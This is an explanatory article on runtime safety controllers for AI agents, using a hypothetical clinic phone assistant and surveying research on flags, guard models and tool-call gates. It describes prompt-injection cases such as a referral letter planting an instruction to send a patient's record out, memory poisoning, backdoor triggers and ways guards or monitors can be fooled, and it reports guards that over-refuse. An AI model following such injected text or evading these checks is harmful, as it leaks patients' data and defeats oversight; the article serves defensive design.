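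The team built a program called APSIS that looks for such bugs without running the agent. It translates the code into a graph of steps, connections and shared fields, labels each field with its merge rule, and compares the graph with 12 bug patterns. The pattern that covers the clinic's lost write matches when two steps write to the same field, the field keeps only the last write, and neither step leads to the other, so the graph doesn't determine which finishes first.

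Chen and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 buggy workflows and their fixed versions, drawn from six of the frameworks. It found 84% of the bugs, and 91% of its warnings were correct. It wrongly flagged about 11 of the 135 fixed versions. It found 81% of the bugs in shared state, compared with 31% when it used only patterns that depend on the graph's layout. The frameworks' own validators accepted all 135 buggy workflows. Three language models found 77% to 88% of the bugs, but they also flagged about half to two thirds of the fixed versions.

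These are good results for a check that takes less than a second. However, the team included only bugs that left a trace in the code, so the 84% doesn't cover faults that appear only at run time. The more convincing test was on current projects, where APSIS found 36 new bugs that the maintainers fixed or confirmed, at least half of them in shared state. In one project, a shared slot for conversation identifiers meant that a person's approval could resume the wrong run, which is the same mistake as recording a verdict without identifying its input.

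One of the collected reports concerns a jailbreak check in a sample workflow for Microsoft's Agent Framework. The check sent its result as a `JailbreakDecision`, but no later step accepted that type of message, so the result was lost. Chen and colleagues don't say whether a jailbreak got through, but one could in a design that treats a missing result as no jailbreak. If the flag had started as pending, it would have stayed pending, and the first tool call held for it would have exposed the fault.

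In their LangGraph example, parallel steps write to a field that has no merge rule, and the team incorrectly says that one write silently overwrites the other. According to LangChain's documentation page *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE*, LangGraph raises an error in this case because it can't determine which value to keep. The bug report that the team cites for the silent overwrite has this error's name, slightly misspelled, in its title. The team mentions both outcomes in a later example from an NVIDIA toolkit.

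LangGraph can still lose a flag when the writes happen in different stages of a run. According to LangChain's documentation, each update overwrites the previous value if the field has no reducer. If the emergency check ran in one stage and the toxicity check in the next, and both wrote to the same field, the second check's value would replace the first's without any error.

An error is better than a lost flag, but if it crashes the program, a man with chest pain is left on a dead line. The clinic's software should catch the error and transfer him.

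### Checks that change the text

Some checks also modify the input, for example by masking a patient's phone number. NVIDIA warns that when such checks run in parallel, the result can depend on which one finishes first and can differ from the result of running them in order. It recommends running them one after another.

Suppose one check masks phone numbers in the referral letter while another removes hidden text, and both start from the original. If the masking check finishes last, its version overwrites the cleaned one and the hidden text returns. This is another lost write, this time to the letter itself. Taking a maximum won't help, because neither version ranks above the other.

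A related problem occurs if the injection classifier runs before the second check restores the hidden text, because it then clears a version of the letter that the model never receives. The mismatch is detectable because the fingerprint recorded with the verdict doesn't match the letter in the context. The program can avoid the problem by making all changes first, fingerprinting the result, and then giving that version to the classifiers and the model.

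### Who may write a flag

Each component should be able to write only what its job requires:

| Component | What it may write |
|---|---|
| Program that starts the checks | New records with the status "pending" |
| Guard classifier | Its verdict on one risk, for the input it received |
| Controller | An error when the deadline passes |
| Authorised staff | Releases |
| Main model | Nothing |

The model gets no access to the flags because it reads hostile text. If it could clear flags, the letter could tell it to clear the flag the letter had triggered. If it could set them, an injection could make it raise so many false emergencies that the nurses stop taking them seriously. If the model notices an emergency that the classifiers missed, it can propose a transfer as an ordinary tool call.

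Developers usually have to enforce this themselves. According to LangChain's documentation, a step in LangGraph can write to any field in the state, including fields outside its declared input, and tools can update the state too. A merge rule doesn't prevent misuse either. LangChain's *Overwrite* describes a wrapper that replaces a field's value and bypasses its reducer. Two such writes to one field in the same step cause an error, but a single one succeeds. Keeping the maximum value therefore protects flags from timing errors, but a component with write access can still erase them.

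One option is to keep the flags in a separate database and give the model's tools no credentials for it. A simpler option is to check every update from the model or a tool and reject any that would change a flag.

The flags also shouldn't exist only as text in the conversation. A letter can contain the sentence "Safety check passed", and software that searches the conversation for a verdict might accept it. Messages can also disappear. In one project that Chen and colleagues examined, the message history had no merge rule, so a single write wiped it. The model's context can include a copy of a flag to help the model word its reply better, as long as the controller uses the stored record.

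### How long a flag lasts

A toxicity flag can usually expire after one turn, because the caller's next message may be civil. The operator can keep the record, but it shouldn't affect how the assistant handles the rest of the conversation.

An emergency flag should last until a person releases it. A caller may say a minute later that he feels better, and the classifier may correctly clear that message, but he could still be having a heart attack. The flag should also remain after he hangs up, because someone may need to call him back. The flag therefore has to be kept in storage that outlasts the run.

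Releasing a flag can use the same kind of saved pause as an approval in the Agents SDK. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pause for a question about dismissing an employee for expense fraud. The reviewer sees the draft answer, the risk rating and the relevant policy, and the program then records the decision. A nurse could release a flag in the same way, but the clinic should transfer the caller first, because he can't wait for a review.

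An injection flag should last as long as the suspect content, or anything derived from it, is in use. If the assistant summarises the letter and saves the summary in the patient's file, the summary may repeat the instruction to send the record out, perhaps in words that the classifier doesn't recognise. The summary's fingerprint differs from the letter's, so a lookup by fingerprint finds no raised flag. Another agent could later open the file and follow the instruction.

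To prevent this, the summary has to inherit the letter's flag. If y is derived from x₁ to xₙ, then

flag(y) = max(flag(x₁), …, flag(xₙ), the classifier's own verdict on y)

A model may use any part of its context, so x₁ to xₙ should include everything in the context when it wrote y. Once the letter is in the context, the flag therefore spreads to everything the model writes afterwards, including harmless text such as the time of an appointment.

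### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, spreads labels in the same way. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES, which gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from both kinds is untrusted, as when taking a maximum. The confidentiality label can be a list of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two sources, only people on both lists may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

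Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels against a set of rules. One rule allows an action with consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another lets the agent send data only to people permitted to read it. At the clinic, the second rule would stop the record from reaching the address in the letter even if the injection classifier had missed the attack.

An injection flag depends on a classifier recognising an attack, whereas FIDES labels the letter untrusted because it came from outside, whatever it contains. A cleverly worded injection therefore can't avoid the label. The drawback is that every harmless letter gets the same label and restrictions.

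Costa and colleagues measured both effects on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. By their own count, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent without rules, and none succeeded once the rules were on. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack shows the cost:

| Part of the benchmark | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
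| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The zero depends partly on how the team chose the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive in a field they had wrongly trusted. An operator doesn't have a list of future attacks, so they may trust the wrong source. FIDES also assumes that the user is trustworthy, so it isn't a defence against jailbreaks.

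FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by keeping untrusted data out of the main model's context. It stores the text of an email in a variable, and the main model gets only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the email and answer questions about it. An operator can also allow a limited release by restricting the answer to yes or no and letting the agent act on it, on the grounds that one bit is very unlikely to carry an injection. The tests above didn't use this restriction because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it.

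Labels are now available in a mainstream toolkit, Microsoft's Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as a component of the framework. FIDES labels spread automatically through tool calls.

The clinic could use a similar method to keep an injection flag from lasting for the whole call, but the parallel design makes this harder. FIDES labels a letter as untrusted before the model reads it, so it can hide the text in time. A parallel classifier may raise its flag only after the model has read the letter and written several sentences. The program has to return to the state it saved before the letter arrived, discard everything the model has written since, and run the model again without the letter. This must not erase the caller's messages or any emergency flag they raised, so the program should restore the model's context but leave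 the flag records unchanged.

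## How the controller decides instead of the model

By the time the clinic's assistant reaches the gate, the controller has the flags, the tool calls that the model proposes, and a record of where each piece of text came from. From these it chooses one of five outcomes, listed here from the lowest rank to the highest:

- Allow the call.
- Ask the user a question before deciding.
- Block the call and let the model carry on without it.
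- Give a scripted reply in place of the model's output. The script may end the conversation.
- Transfer the user to a person and discard the model's output.

### A decision table for the clinic

Each cell in the table gives the outcome for one raised flag and one proposed action. "Script" means a scripted reply. The last column covers turns in which the model proposes no tool call.

| Raised flag, and whose words raised it | Send a record outside | Book an appointment | Reply only |
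|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | Ask | Allow | Allow |
| Injection, the letter | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Jailbreak, the caller | Block | Allow | Script |
| Abuse after a warning, the caller | Script | Script | Script |
| Emergency, only the letter | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Emergency, the caller | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |

Even with no flags, the assistant asks before it sends a record, because nobody can recall one. When several rows apply, the controller takes the highest-ranking outcome among them. Let F = {f₁, …, fₙ} be the set of raised flags, each paired with the source of the text that raised it, and let r(f, a) be the table's entry for flag f and action a. Then

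decision(F, a) = max(r(none, a), r(f₁, a), …, r(fₙ, a))

Suppose the clinic's caller has already had a warning about his language, so the toxicity rule would now end the call. He swears at the assistant again and mentions the pain in his chest. The referral letter contains its planted instruction, and the model proposes two calls:

| Proposed call | No flag | Injection | Abuse | Emergency | Decision |
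|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the record | Ask | Block | Script | Transfer | Transfer |
| Book for Thursday | Allow | Allow | Script | Transfer | Transfer |

The controller drops both tool calls and transfers the man, who may be having a heart attack, to a nurse. MAS-Guard picks the strictest response that applies, which is reasonable when choosing between blocking a tool call and asking for confirmation. Here the strictest response would be to hang up on him. The ranking of responses has to reflect how much harm each one would do if it were the wrong choice.

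The injection flag makes no difference in this turn, because the transfer already discards the tool call that would send the record. A few minutes later, the nurse finds a pulled muscle, releases the emergency flag and returns the caller to the assistant to book his appointment. The abuse flag has expired, but the letter is still in the context, and the model again proposes sending the record. Only the injection flag is still in force, so the controller stops the model from sending the record but allows the booking.

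The controller allows any transfer the model proposes, regardless of the flags, in case the model detects an emergency that the classifier missed. This exception means a letter could trick the model into transferring a healthy caller, which would waste some of the nurse's time.

Only "allow" runs the proposed call, and an extra flag can only move the decision up the ranking, so no flag can unlock a tool. If an operator made an exception for emergencies, such as skipping the confirmation so that a hospital gets the record sooner, an attacker would only have to write in the letter that the patient has collapsed and that the hospital needs his record at a certain address. Under the rules in the table, the assistant asks the caller how he is when an emergency appears only in a document. If the record really is urgent, the nurse can send it.

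The table is small enough to test completely. Each of its five flags can be clear, raised or in error when the deadline passes, so there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 729 cases across the three kinds of action. The error cases use the rules for missing verdicts. A test program can check all 729 cases and confirm, for example, that no record leaves while an injection flag is raised. A developer can't test every case for a model that decides from a prompt, because the number of possible prompts has no practical limit.

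### Rules and priorities in the vLLM Semantic Router

*vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) describes open-source software that already works much like this. It mainly chooses which of several language models should answer a request, such as a cheap one for simple questions. It has 13 types of signal, which are similar to flags. Some come from keyword rules and language detection, others from classifiers for topics, jailbreaks and personal data. The router evaluates the signals in parallel and skips any type that no rule uses.

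Each rule has a priority and combines signals with AND, OR and NOT. If several rules match, the router applies the one with the highest priority, or the one the operator added first if priorities are equal. Each safety rule should therefore have a unique priority, because otherwise reordering a configuration file could change which rule applies. A rule for jailbreaks can make the router return a "fast response", a fixed message in the same format as a model's reply, without sending the request to a model.

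The router can also pick the matching rule with the highest average confidence, which would be a poor choice for the clinic. A keyword match always has a confidence of 1, while the confidence of a match based on similarity to example texts is the similarity score. Suppose the clinic detects emergencies by similarity and bookings by the word "appointment". If the caller's message matched the emergency examples at 0.8 and the booking rule at 1, the router would treat it as a booking. Liu and colleagues make priorities the default for production systems, where predictability matters most.

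The router decides before a model runs, so its rules can't depend on the tool call the model will propose. It could stop the clinic's whole turn, but it couldn't block the record and allow the booking. An agent that has to block one call and allow another in the same turn still needs a controller at its own gate.

Another weakness is that a classifier that returns nothing has the same effect as one that finds nothing, because, by the paper's definition, a condition is true only if the results contain a match. A rule that permits something when no jailbreak is detected would therefore also permit it when the jailbreak classifier returns nothing. The clinic's separate error status prevents this. The router's configuration checker warns about rules that refer to an undefined signal and suggests the closest name. For safety rules, an operator should treat that warning as an error, since a rule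 that depends on a misspelled signal may never fire.

The paper's measurements mostly cover speed and memory. Evaluating 100 five-condition rules took less than half a millisecond, so nearly all of the delay comes from the classifiers. The table shows the median time for the topic, jailbreak and personal-data classifiers running in parallel on one data-centre graphics processor.

| Length of the text | One request at a time | 20 requests at once |
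|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 19 ms | 142 ms |
| 4,096 tokens | 51 ms | 521 ms |
| 32,768 tokens | 756 ms | 9,872 ms |

A caller's message would get its verdicts long before the model finished. But a few people sending very long documents at the same time could delay the verdicts by almost ten seconds, past any deadline the clinic could accept. According to the paper, safety checks add no latency because they run alongside classifiers that the router needs anyway, but this is true only if the safety checks finish no later than the slowest of those classifiers.

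The paper describes other features without reporting results for them. One design uses a stricter jailbreak threshold for financial questions (0.4 instead of 0.65), so an attacker who disguises the topic gets the looser one. Another blocks requests with a jailbreak score of at least 0.9 and attaches a warning to those between 0.4 and 0.9. The tests check that the router can block a jailbreak, but the evaluation gives no miss rate or false alarm rate for jailbreaks. The evidence for the router is therefore much stronger as a way of organising decisions than as a defence.

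### When to ask the user

Asking a person for approval is useful when an action is neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful, but people get used to approving everything if the controller asks too often. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a guard model to choose between executing an action, asking about it and refusing it. They measured how often models asked about actions that should just run, and how often they ran actions they should have asked about. Models without special training tended to make fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. DeepSeek-V3 asked needlessly about only 3.7% of harmless actions, but it would have run more than 57% of the actions it should have asked about.

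An operator can adjust this balance without retraining the guard. The model gives a probability to each choice, p_E for execute, p_A for ask and p_R for refuse. If refusing is the most probable choice, the guard refuses. Otherwise it executes the action when

p_E / (p_E + p_A) ≥ τ

and asks when the ratio is lower. With probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the ratio is about 0.61, so the guard executes the action at τ = 0.5 and asks at τ = 0.7. No value of τ can turn a refusal into permission. Chen and colleagues call this a safety floor, but it depends on a model's judgement, and an injection that makes refusal look less likely would get around it. The "block" entries in the clinic's table don't have this weakness as long as the flags are right.

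The controller should write the confirmation question by filling in a fixed sentence from the tool call's arguments, so that the caller hears exactly what will leave the clinic and where it will go. If the model writes the question, a misled model may ask, "Shall I send the usual paperwork?" The person who answers also must not be the likely attacker. A user who is trying to jailbreak the assistant would confirm his own request, so in that case the controller follows the table and blocks the record instead of asking.

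### Giving the flag back to the model

Some systems detect problems with a separate classifier but leave the response to the main model. LiveKit's *How to Build a Background Observer for Voice AI Guardrails* describes such a system for a ride-share company's support line. The main model, which is small and fast, talks to the caller. Each time the caller speaks, a more capable model reads the last ten caller turns in the background and returns separate true-or-false verdicts on emergencies, threats, discrimination, fraud and harassment. For each new problem, the program adds a policy message to the main model's context, and the main model can act on it in its next turn.

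This keeps the conversation fast and lets the model respond tactfully. The fraud message, for example, instructs it to keep collecting information without accusing the caller. A fixed script would do this badly because the right response depends on what the caller has just said.

The design is much weaker in an emergency. The emergency message tells the model to use the escalation tool and keep the caller on the line, while the threat message tells it to end the call if the threats continue. A frightened caller who threatens his driver could trigger both, and no rule determines which takes priority. The model also has to call the escalation tool itself. If it doesn't, or if the caller collapses before the model's next turn, nobody gets an alert. If the background check fails, the program only logs the error, although the caller's next remark starts another check.

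The program also appends the observer's free-text analysis to the policy message. If a caller says a supervisor has approved a refund, the analysis may repeat the claim, and the main model receives it with the authority of a system message. Using fixed wording instead of the analysis would prevent this. Either way, the observer would miss the clinic's letter, because it reads only what the caller says.

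*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIAD, a system that gives the model feedback but can still block its actions. Before any tool runs, a guard model reads the agent's task, history and proposed action. The guard can let the action proceed, refuse it or send it back with an explanation of what is wrong. If the guard sends it back, the agent revises its plan and the guard checks the new action. After three failed attempts, the run ends without executing the call.

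In the clinic example, the guard might return an explanation that the caller asked only for an appointment and that the instruction to send his record came from the letter. The model could then book the appointment without sending the record. If the guard could only accept or reject the whole plan, stopping the record from being sent would also stop the booking.

Sun and colleagues tested TRIAD on four agents, using tasks from Agent Security Bench with direct or indirect injections. On average, it cut the attack success rate from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised the share of tasks completed from 28.45% to 68.60%. Most of the gain in completed tasks came from training the guard to send plans back with feedback. Without that training, about half as many attacks succeeded (about 5.5%), but the same guard model refused so much that the agents completed just 26% of their tasks.

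The benefit also depends on the agent. Under indirect injections, the guard raised Qwen3-32B's task completion from 1.6% to 61.6%. It raised GPT-5.1's only from 70.4% to 72.8%, though the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27.4% to 11.4%. The tests used simulated tools and two of the benchmark's five attack templates. The attacks were fixed and not adapted to the guard, so an attacker who knew how it worked could probably succeed more often.

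No tool runs in TRIAD until the guard approves it, so any attack that still succeeds by using a tool must have got past the guard. The guard is a language model that reads the same hostile text as the agent, so one injection may mislead both. A plain-code rule that forbids sending records while an injection flag is set can't fail in this way.

The two approaches work well together. When the controller blocks the record, it can return a fixed message to the model, such as "This call is not permitted. Continue with the caller's other requests." The model can then finish the booking, and the block stays in place however the model interprets the message. The clinic needs a limit on repeated attempts, because a misled model may keep proposing the same call with small changes. In the language model tests in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven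 Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) blocked the forbidden call and asked the model again, then handed control to a person at the fourth refusal in a row.

Even a bare block is feedback, because the agent then tries something else. *What Can Be Enforced?* compared runs of 389 tasks with and without a gate. With a strict judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With a more lenient judge, the numbers were 29 and 22, which is no clear improvement. Chance variation between runs may explain some of the attacks that succeeded only with the gate. They are still a good reason to test a controller on live runs, because scoring its decisions on old logs can't show what the agent would have done after a block.

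### What a gate can enforce

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a gate enforces a policy if it never lets a forbidden sequence of actions through and never interferes with a compliant one. The paper's first theorem gives two conditions for this, assuming the flags are always correct. Every violation must become final at a particular action, so that blocking that action prevents the violation, and the gate must have enough memory to recognise the action when the model proposes it.

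The gate can perfectly enforce the policy "after a patient withdraws permission, send nothing more", whatever the model has read or written. The first record sent after the withdrawal would violate the policy irreversibly, and the gate needs to track only whether the patient has withdrawn permission. A daily limit on the number of records sent works the same way, except that the gate has to keep a count.

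The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about flags. A program can check a withdrawal or a count exactly, but a classifier has to judge whether a letter contains an injection, so a policy based on that flag is only as reliable as the classifier.

The paper also shows that if rules use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can work out in every case whether a rule set will ever forbid anything. The analysis is still possible for a restricted set of rules, including spending caps and "nothing after withdrawal". This is a good reason to keep the controller's rules simple, since an operator will want to know before deployment whether a rule can ever fire.

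These results extend work much older than language models. According to *What Can Be Enforced?*, Schneider showed in 2000 that execution monitors, which watch a program's actions and can stop it, enforce only safety properties, meaning policies whose violations happen at a definite point. Researchers in reinforcement learning later built "shields" that check each action of a learned system before it takes effect. These shields require a program that can determine exactly whether a state is safe, but an agent's controller often has to rely on a classifier.

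Robot designers use the same division of labour. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must not touch the stove. Its learned behaviour may be good on average, but a separate layer prevents that action. In the team's own system, an observer model checks the main model's proposed response and can filter it, have it regenerated or redirect the conversation. The team has used the system for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They claim no absolute guarantee, because the observer has to estimate things like a person's emotional state, and because social norms are hard to turn into rules.

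Baheri and Wei bring in supervisory control, a branch of engineering in which a separate controller limits what a machine may do next. They treat the language model as an unpredictable operator and describe the agent's situation with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether it can write to a protected folder. For each situation s, the shield has a list D(s) of permitted actions, which always includes stopping and handing over to a person. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, the greatest possible risk of harm within k more actions is

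Vₖ(s) = max over a in D(s) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

where V is always 1 once the harm has happened and 0 after a stop. In every other situation, V₀ is 0.

The formula always uses the worst permitted action, so the limit holds for any model behind the shield, even one that follows an attacker's instructions. An operator can also replace the model without recalculating the limit. Suppose each record the clinic's assistant sends has a 0.1% chance of reaching the wrong person. If the assistant can send up to 20 records during a call, the risk that at least one reaches the wrong person is at most 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. If the shield permits only one record, the risk is at most 0.1%.

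In practice nobody knows P exactly, so the method estimates it from logs and adds a margin for error. In a file-system test, one shield kept seven controllers, six of them built on language models, from causing any unsafe outcome in 1,050 runs. That result is still statistically compatible with a true rate of unsafe outcomes of about 0.3%.

The method makes demanding assumptions. The chosen facts must include everything that affects what an action will do. If an action's effects vary slightly with history that the facts leave out, the limit gets looser with every step. Over 20 steps, a variation of 0.01 in the paper's measure can add as much as 10 percentage points to the risk. The engineer must also know every possible result of each tool call, though not how likely each result is.

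Another assumption is that stopping is always safe. This is usually true for an agent that manages files, but when a caller has chest pain, stopping is safe only if somebody takes over.

### When something has to happen

*What Can Be Enforced?* gives an example of a policy no gate can enforce: every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the payment can't be undone. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have come. An older kind of monitor, the edit automaton, could hold the payment until the agent confirms it and then release both.

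"Every emergency must reach a nurse" has the same form. A gate can stop the assistant from hanging up, booking a routine appointment or sending a record, but the caller may still never speak to anyone. The gate also can't delay the emergency until a nurse is ready. A 30-second deadline helps a little because the controller can then detect that nobody has answered, but it can't make someone answer by blocking more tool calls.

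The clinic's controller should therefore start the transfer itself, as well as judge the model's proposals. Ordinary code should do this as soon as the emergency flag goes up, even if the model has proposed nothing and is still writing its reply. The escalation tool in LiveKit's sample code only writes a log entry, sets a field and returns a message saying that a specialist will call back within two minutes. If a developer copied it without connecting it to a real safety team, the assistant would promise help without alerting anyone.

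A connected call isn't enough evidence either, because voicemail also answers calls. The controller can ask the nurse to press a key and count the transfer as complete only after she does. Until then, it should keep the caller on the line and play a script that tells him to call an ambulance if the pain is severe or he has trouble breathing. If nobody presses the key within 30 seconds, the controller tries the next number. If it runs out of numbers, it tells the caller that it couldn't reach anyone and that he should call an ambulance now, and it leaves the emergency flag set so that staff will call him back.

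## What the flags protect against and where they are weak

The controller's rules work only if the flags are right, and a classifier can flag only the text or actions it receives. The simplest setup checks just the user's first message, so it misses most of the ways hostile text can reach a model.

### What a check on the first message misses

| Where the content comes from | Would a check on the first user message see it? | What a useful check needs |
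|---|---|---|
| User message | Only the first one | Each new message, with the earlier turns |
| Web page | No, the agent opens it later | The page text, before the model acts on it |
| Document | Only if it comes with the message | The full text, including hidden text |
| Tool result | No | The result and the user's request |
| Tool arguments | No, the model writes them later | The exact call, held at the gate |
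| Memory | No, the program loads it separately | The saved text and its original source |
| Image | Only if it comes with the message and the classifier can read images | The picture, or the words extracted from it |
| Speech | Only as a transcript | The transcript and the recogniser's confidence |
| Message from another agent | No | The message and any flags on its sources |

Memory is hard to protect because an attack may take effect months later. When an agent loads a saved summary of a hostile letter, the current caller and his message may both be innocent. The check has to run when the agent loads the summary, and it has to take into account where the text came from.

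With images and speech, the classifier and the main model may work from different inputs. A text classifier misses an instruction in a photographed letter unless other software extracts the words first. On a phone call, the classifier may get a faulty transcript while a voice model processes the original audio.

Tool arguments are the most useful place to check. The text that misled the model could have come from any source in the table, but the model still has to propose a tool call to send the record. A check at the gate can inspect that call regardless of how the attack got in.

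### Coverage in OpenAI's Agents SDK

The Agents SDK offers several kinds of check, and each covers only part of a run. OpenAI's developer guide and the SDK's documentation give these rules:

| Check | When it runs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail | On the input to the first agent | Later agents, and anything a tool fetches |
| Output guardrail | On the output of the agent that gives the final answer | Other agents' output, and all tool calls |
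| Tool guardrail | Before or after calls to a function tool that has one | Handoffs, hosted tools and built-in tools |
| Human approval | Before a tool call that the developer has marked for review | Tools the developer hasn't marked |

Suppose the clinic splits its assistant into a reception agent, which answers the phone, and a records agent, which takes over the call and can send files. The developer puts a strict input guardrail on the records agent because that agent can do the most damage. The guardrail never runs, because the records agent isn't first in the chain. An output guardrail on the reception agent doesn't run either if the records agent gives the final answer. But a tool guardrail on the function that sends records runs no matter which agent calls it.

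Tool guardrails can also inspect a tool's result and replace it with a rejection message. This can keep a hostile letter from reaching the model if the clinic fetches letters with its own function, but the guardrails don't check letters that the model finds with OpenAI's hosted file search.

The documentation is easy to misread. In the Japanese edition, OpenAI states broadly that tool guardrails run on every call to a function tool, but explains on the same page that developers configure them on each tool, which agrees with the narrower rule in the guide. OpenAI also notes there that the SDK doesn't yet offer a direct way to add tool guardrails to an agent that another agent uses as a tool.

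Tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to outside software, fall into both groups. Arcjet, which sells a competing product, says OpenAI's guide includes tools converted from local MCP servers if the developer configures guardrails for them, but excludes hosted MCP tools.

Human approval fills some of these gaps. It works after a handoff and inside a nested agent, and developers can use it for shell commands, which tool guardrails don't cover. OpenAI's separate Guardrails library includes a ready-made agent that runs the library's injection check before and after each tool call. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI applied jailbreak checks only to the agent's input and output.

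### Which stage stops which hazard

In *S³*, Xiao, Wang and Sun (2026) tested what a check at each stage of a run contributes. Their system, also called S³, uses a separate guard agent to run six checks, one for each stage. Their benchmark, MSRB, has 675 household tasks, and the agent has 15 simulated tools for actions such as pouring water and switching on appliances.

In the main test, each task combined a harmless job with a hazardous one, such as putting a book on a table and then pouring water onto the television. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran both the agent and the guard. The team introduced the hazard in one of six places:

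- **Prompt:** the user's message asks for the hazardous action.
- **Memory:** a planted memory contains the hazardous request and a plan for it.
- **Plan:** a backdoor in the system prompt produces a hazardous plan when the user's message contains a trigger word.
- **Tool choice:** the test software replaces the agent's tool call with a hazardous one.
- **Execution:** the plan and the tool call are safe, but the test software makes the result hazardous.
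- **Tool result:** a tool returns text that contains the hazardous instruction.

The table shows how often the hazardous action succeeded when the guard had only one of the checks, with a column for each place where the hazard entered.

| Check | Prompt | Memory | Plan | Tool choice | Execution | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 57.8% | 95.6% | 54.8% |
| Input guardrail | 39.3% | 100% | 100% | 64.4% | 95.6% | 56.3% |
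| Memory check | 100% | 0% | 98.5% | 55.6% | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| Rules for plans | 8.9% | 0% | 3.0% | 51.1% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| Rules for tool calls | 2.2% | 0% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 1.5% |
| Repair after the tool runs | 1.5% | 0% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Tool-result filter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% | 95.6% | 0% |
| All six | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The input guardrail helped only with hazards in the prompt, and it missed more than a third of those. The memory check and the tool-result filter worked perfectly at their own stages but did almost nothing elsewhere.

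The tool-call rules from AgentSpec worked best among the checks that act before a tool runs. A bad prompt, memory or plan leads to a hazardous tool call, so one check at that point could stop most hazards. This is good evidence for checking tool calls before they run. However, Xiao and colleagues caution that the rules were tailored to the risks in MSRB, and a specific rule, such as one about water and televisions, won't stop a danger that nobody has listed.

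The repair check was the only one that helped with hazards during execution. Its 0% means that the guard could fix hazards after they arose, for example by switching off a wet appliance and removing the water, not that none arose. The clinic can't undo the release of a patient's record this way.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The tool-result filter has no obvious way to affect hazards in the tool choice, but the success rate was 77.8% with the filter and 57.8% with no check. When the team repeated the test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the guard, the rate with the filter was 51.1%.

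### Finishing the harmless part of a task

Xiao and colleagues also counted how often the agent finished the harmless job without the hazardous action succeeding. They compared S³ with LlamaFirewall and with SafeHarness, which has four layers of defence.

| System | Prompt | Memory | Plan | Tool choice | Execution | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.2% | 0% | 45.2% |
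| Rules for tool calls | 88.1% | 89.6% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 0% | 79.3% |
| LlamaFirewall | 0.7% | 6.7% | 81.5% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% |
| SafeHarness | 31.1% | 36.3% | 3.0% | 11.1% | 0% | 74.8% |
| S³, blocking only | 0% | 0% | 14.8% | 0% | 0% | 8.9% |
| S³, with recovery | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

The two versions of S³ show that results depend heavily on what the system does after a flag is set. The blocking version detected every hazard and prevented all of them except those during execution, but the agent finished hardly any of its harmless tasks. The full version removes the hazardous part and lets the agent continue. For example, it deletes an injected instruction from a tool result and passes on the rest. The clinic's controller similarly blocks the record and allows the booking.

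The full system's near-perfect scores are stronger evidence about these six hazards than about new ones, because the same team built S³ and the benchmark. The comparison also puts LlamaFirewall at a disadvantage. LlamaFirewall mainly checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions, so it can allow a dangerous action that the user asked for.

S³ needs a lot of computation. Its guard ran 10 to 16 times per task on average, or 25 to 37 times without a filter that skips unnecessary checks. The team doesn't report how long each check takes. If each took two seconds, like Parallax's language-model judge, and they ran one after another, they would add 20 to 32 seconds per task.

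### Stopping the run after a tool result

*PROACT-Agent* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a guard at a single point, after a tool returns its result and before the main model reads it. The guard, a 7-billion-parameter model, reads the whole run so far and either lets the agent continue or ends the run. The team, most of whom work for the carmaker Changan, tested it on AgentDojo with an agent based on Qwen3-32B.

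| Part of the benchmark | Successful attacks, no guard | Successful attacks, with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 36.87% | 0% |
| Slack | 56.62% | 0% |
| Travel | 40.06% | 2.73% |
| Office work | 5.16% | 0% |
| All | 20.82% | 0.40% |

The guard cut successful attacks from 2,173 to 42 out of 10,439. The test is less varied than that total suggests, because it consists of 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, each tried with 11 kinds of attack. The team left out five other kinds of attack that aim to stop the agent from working, since ending the run would give those attackers what they want.

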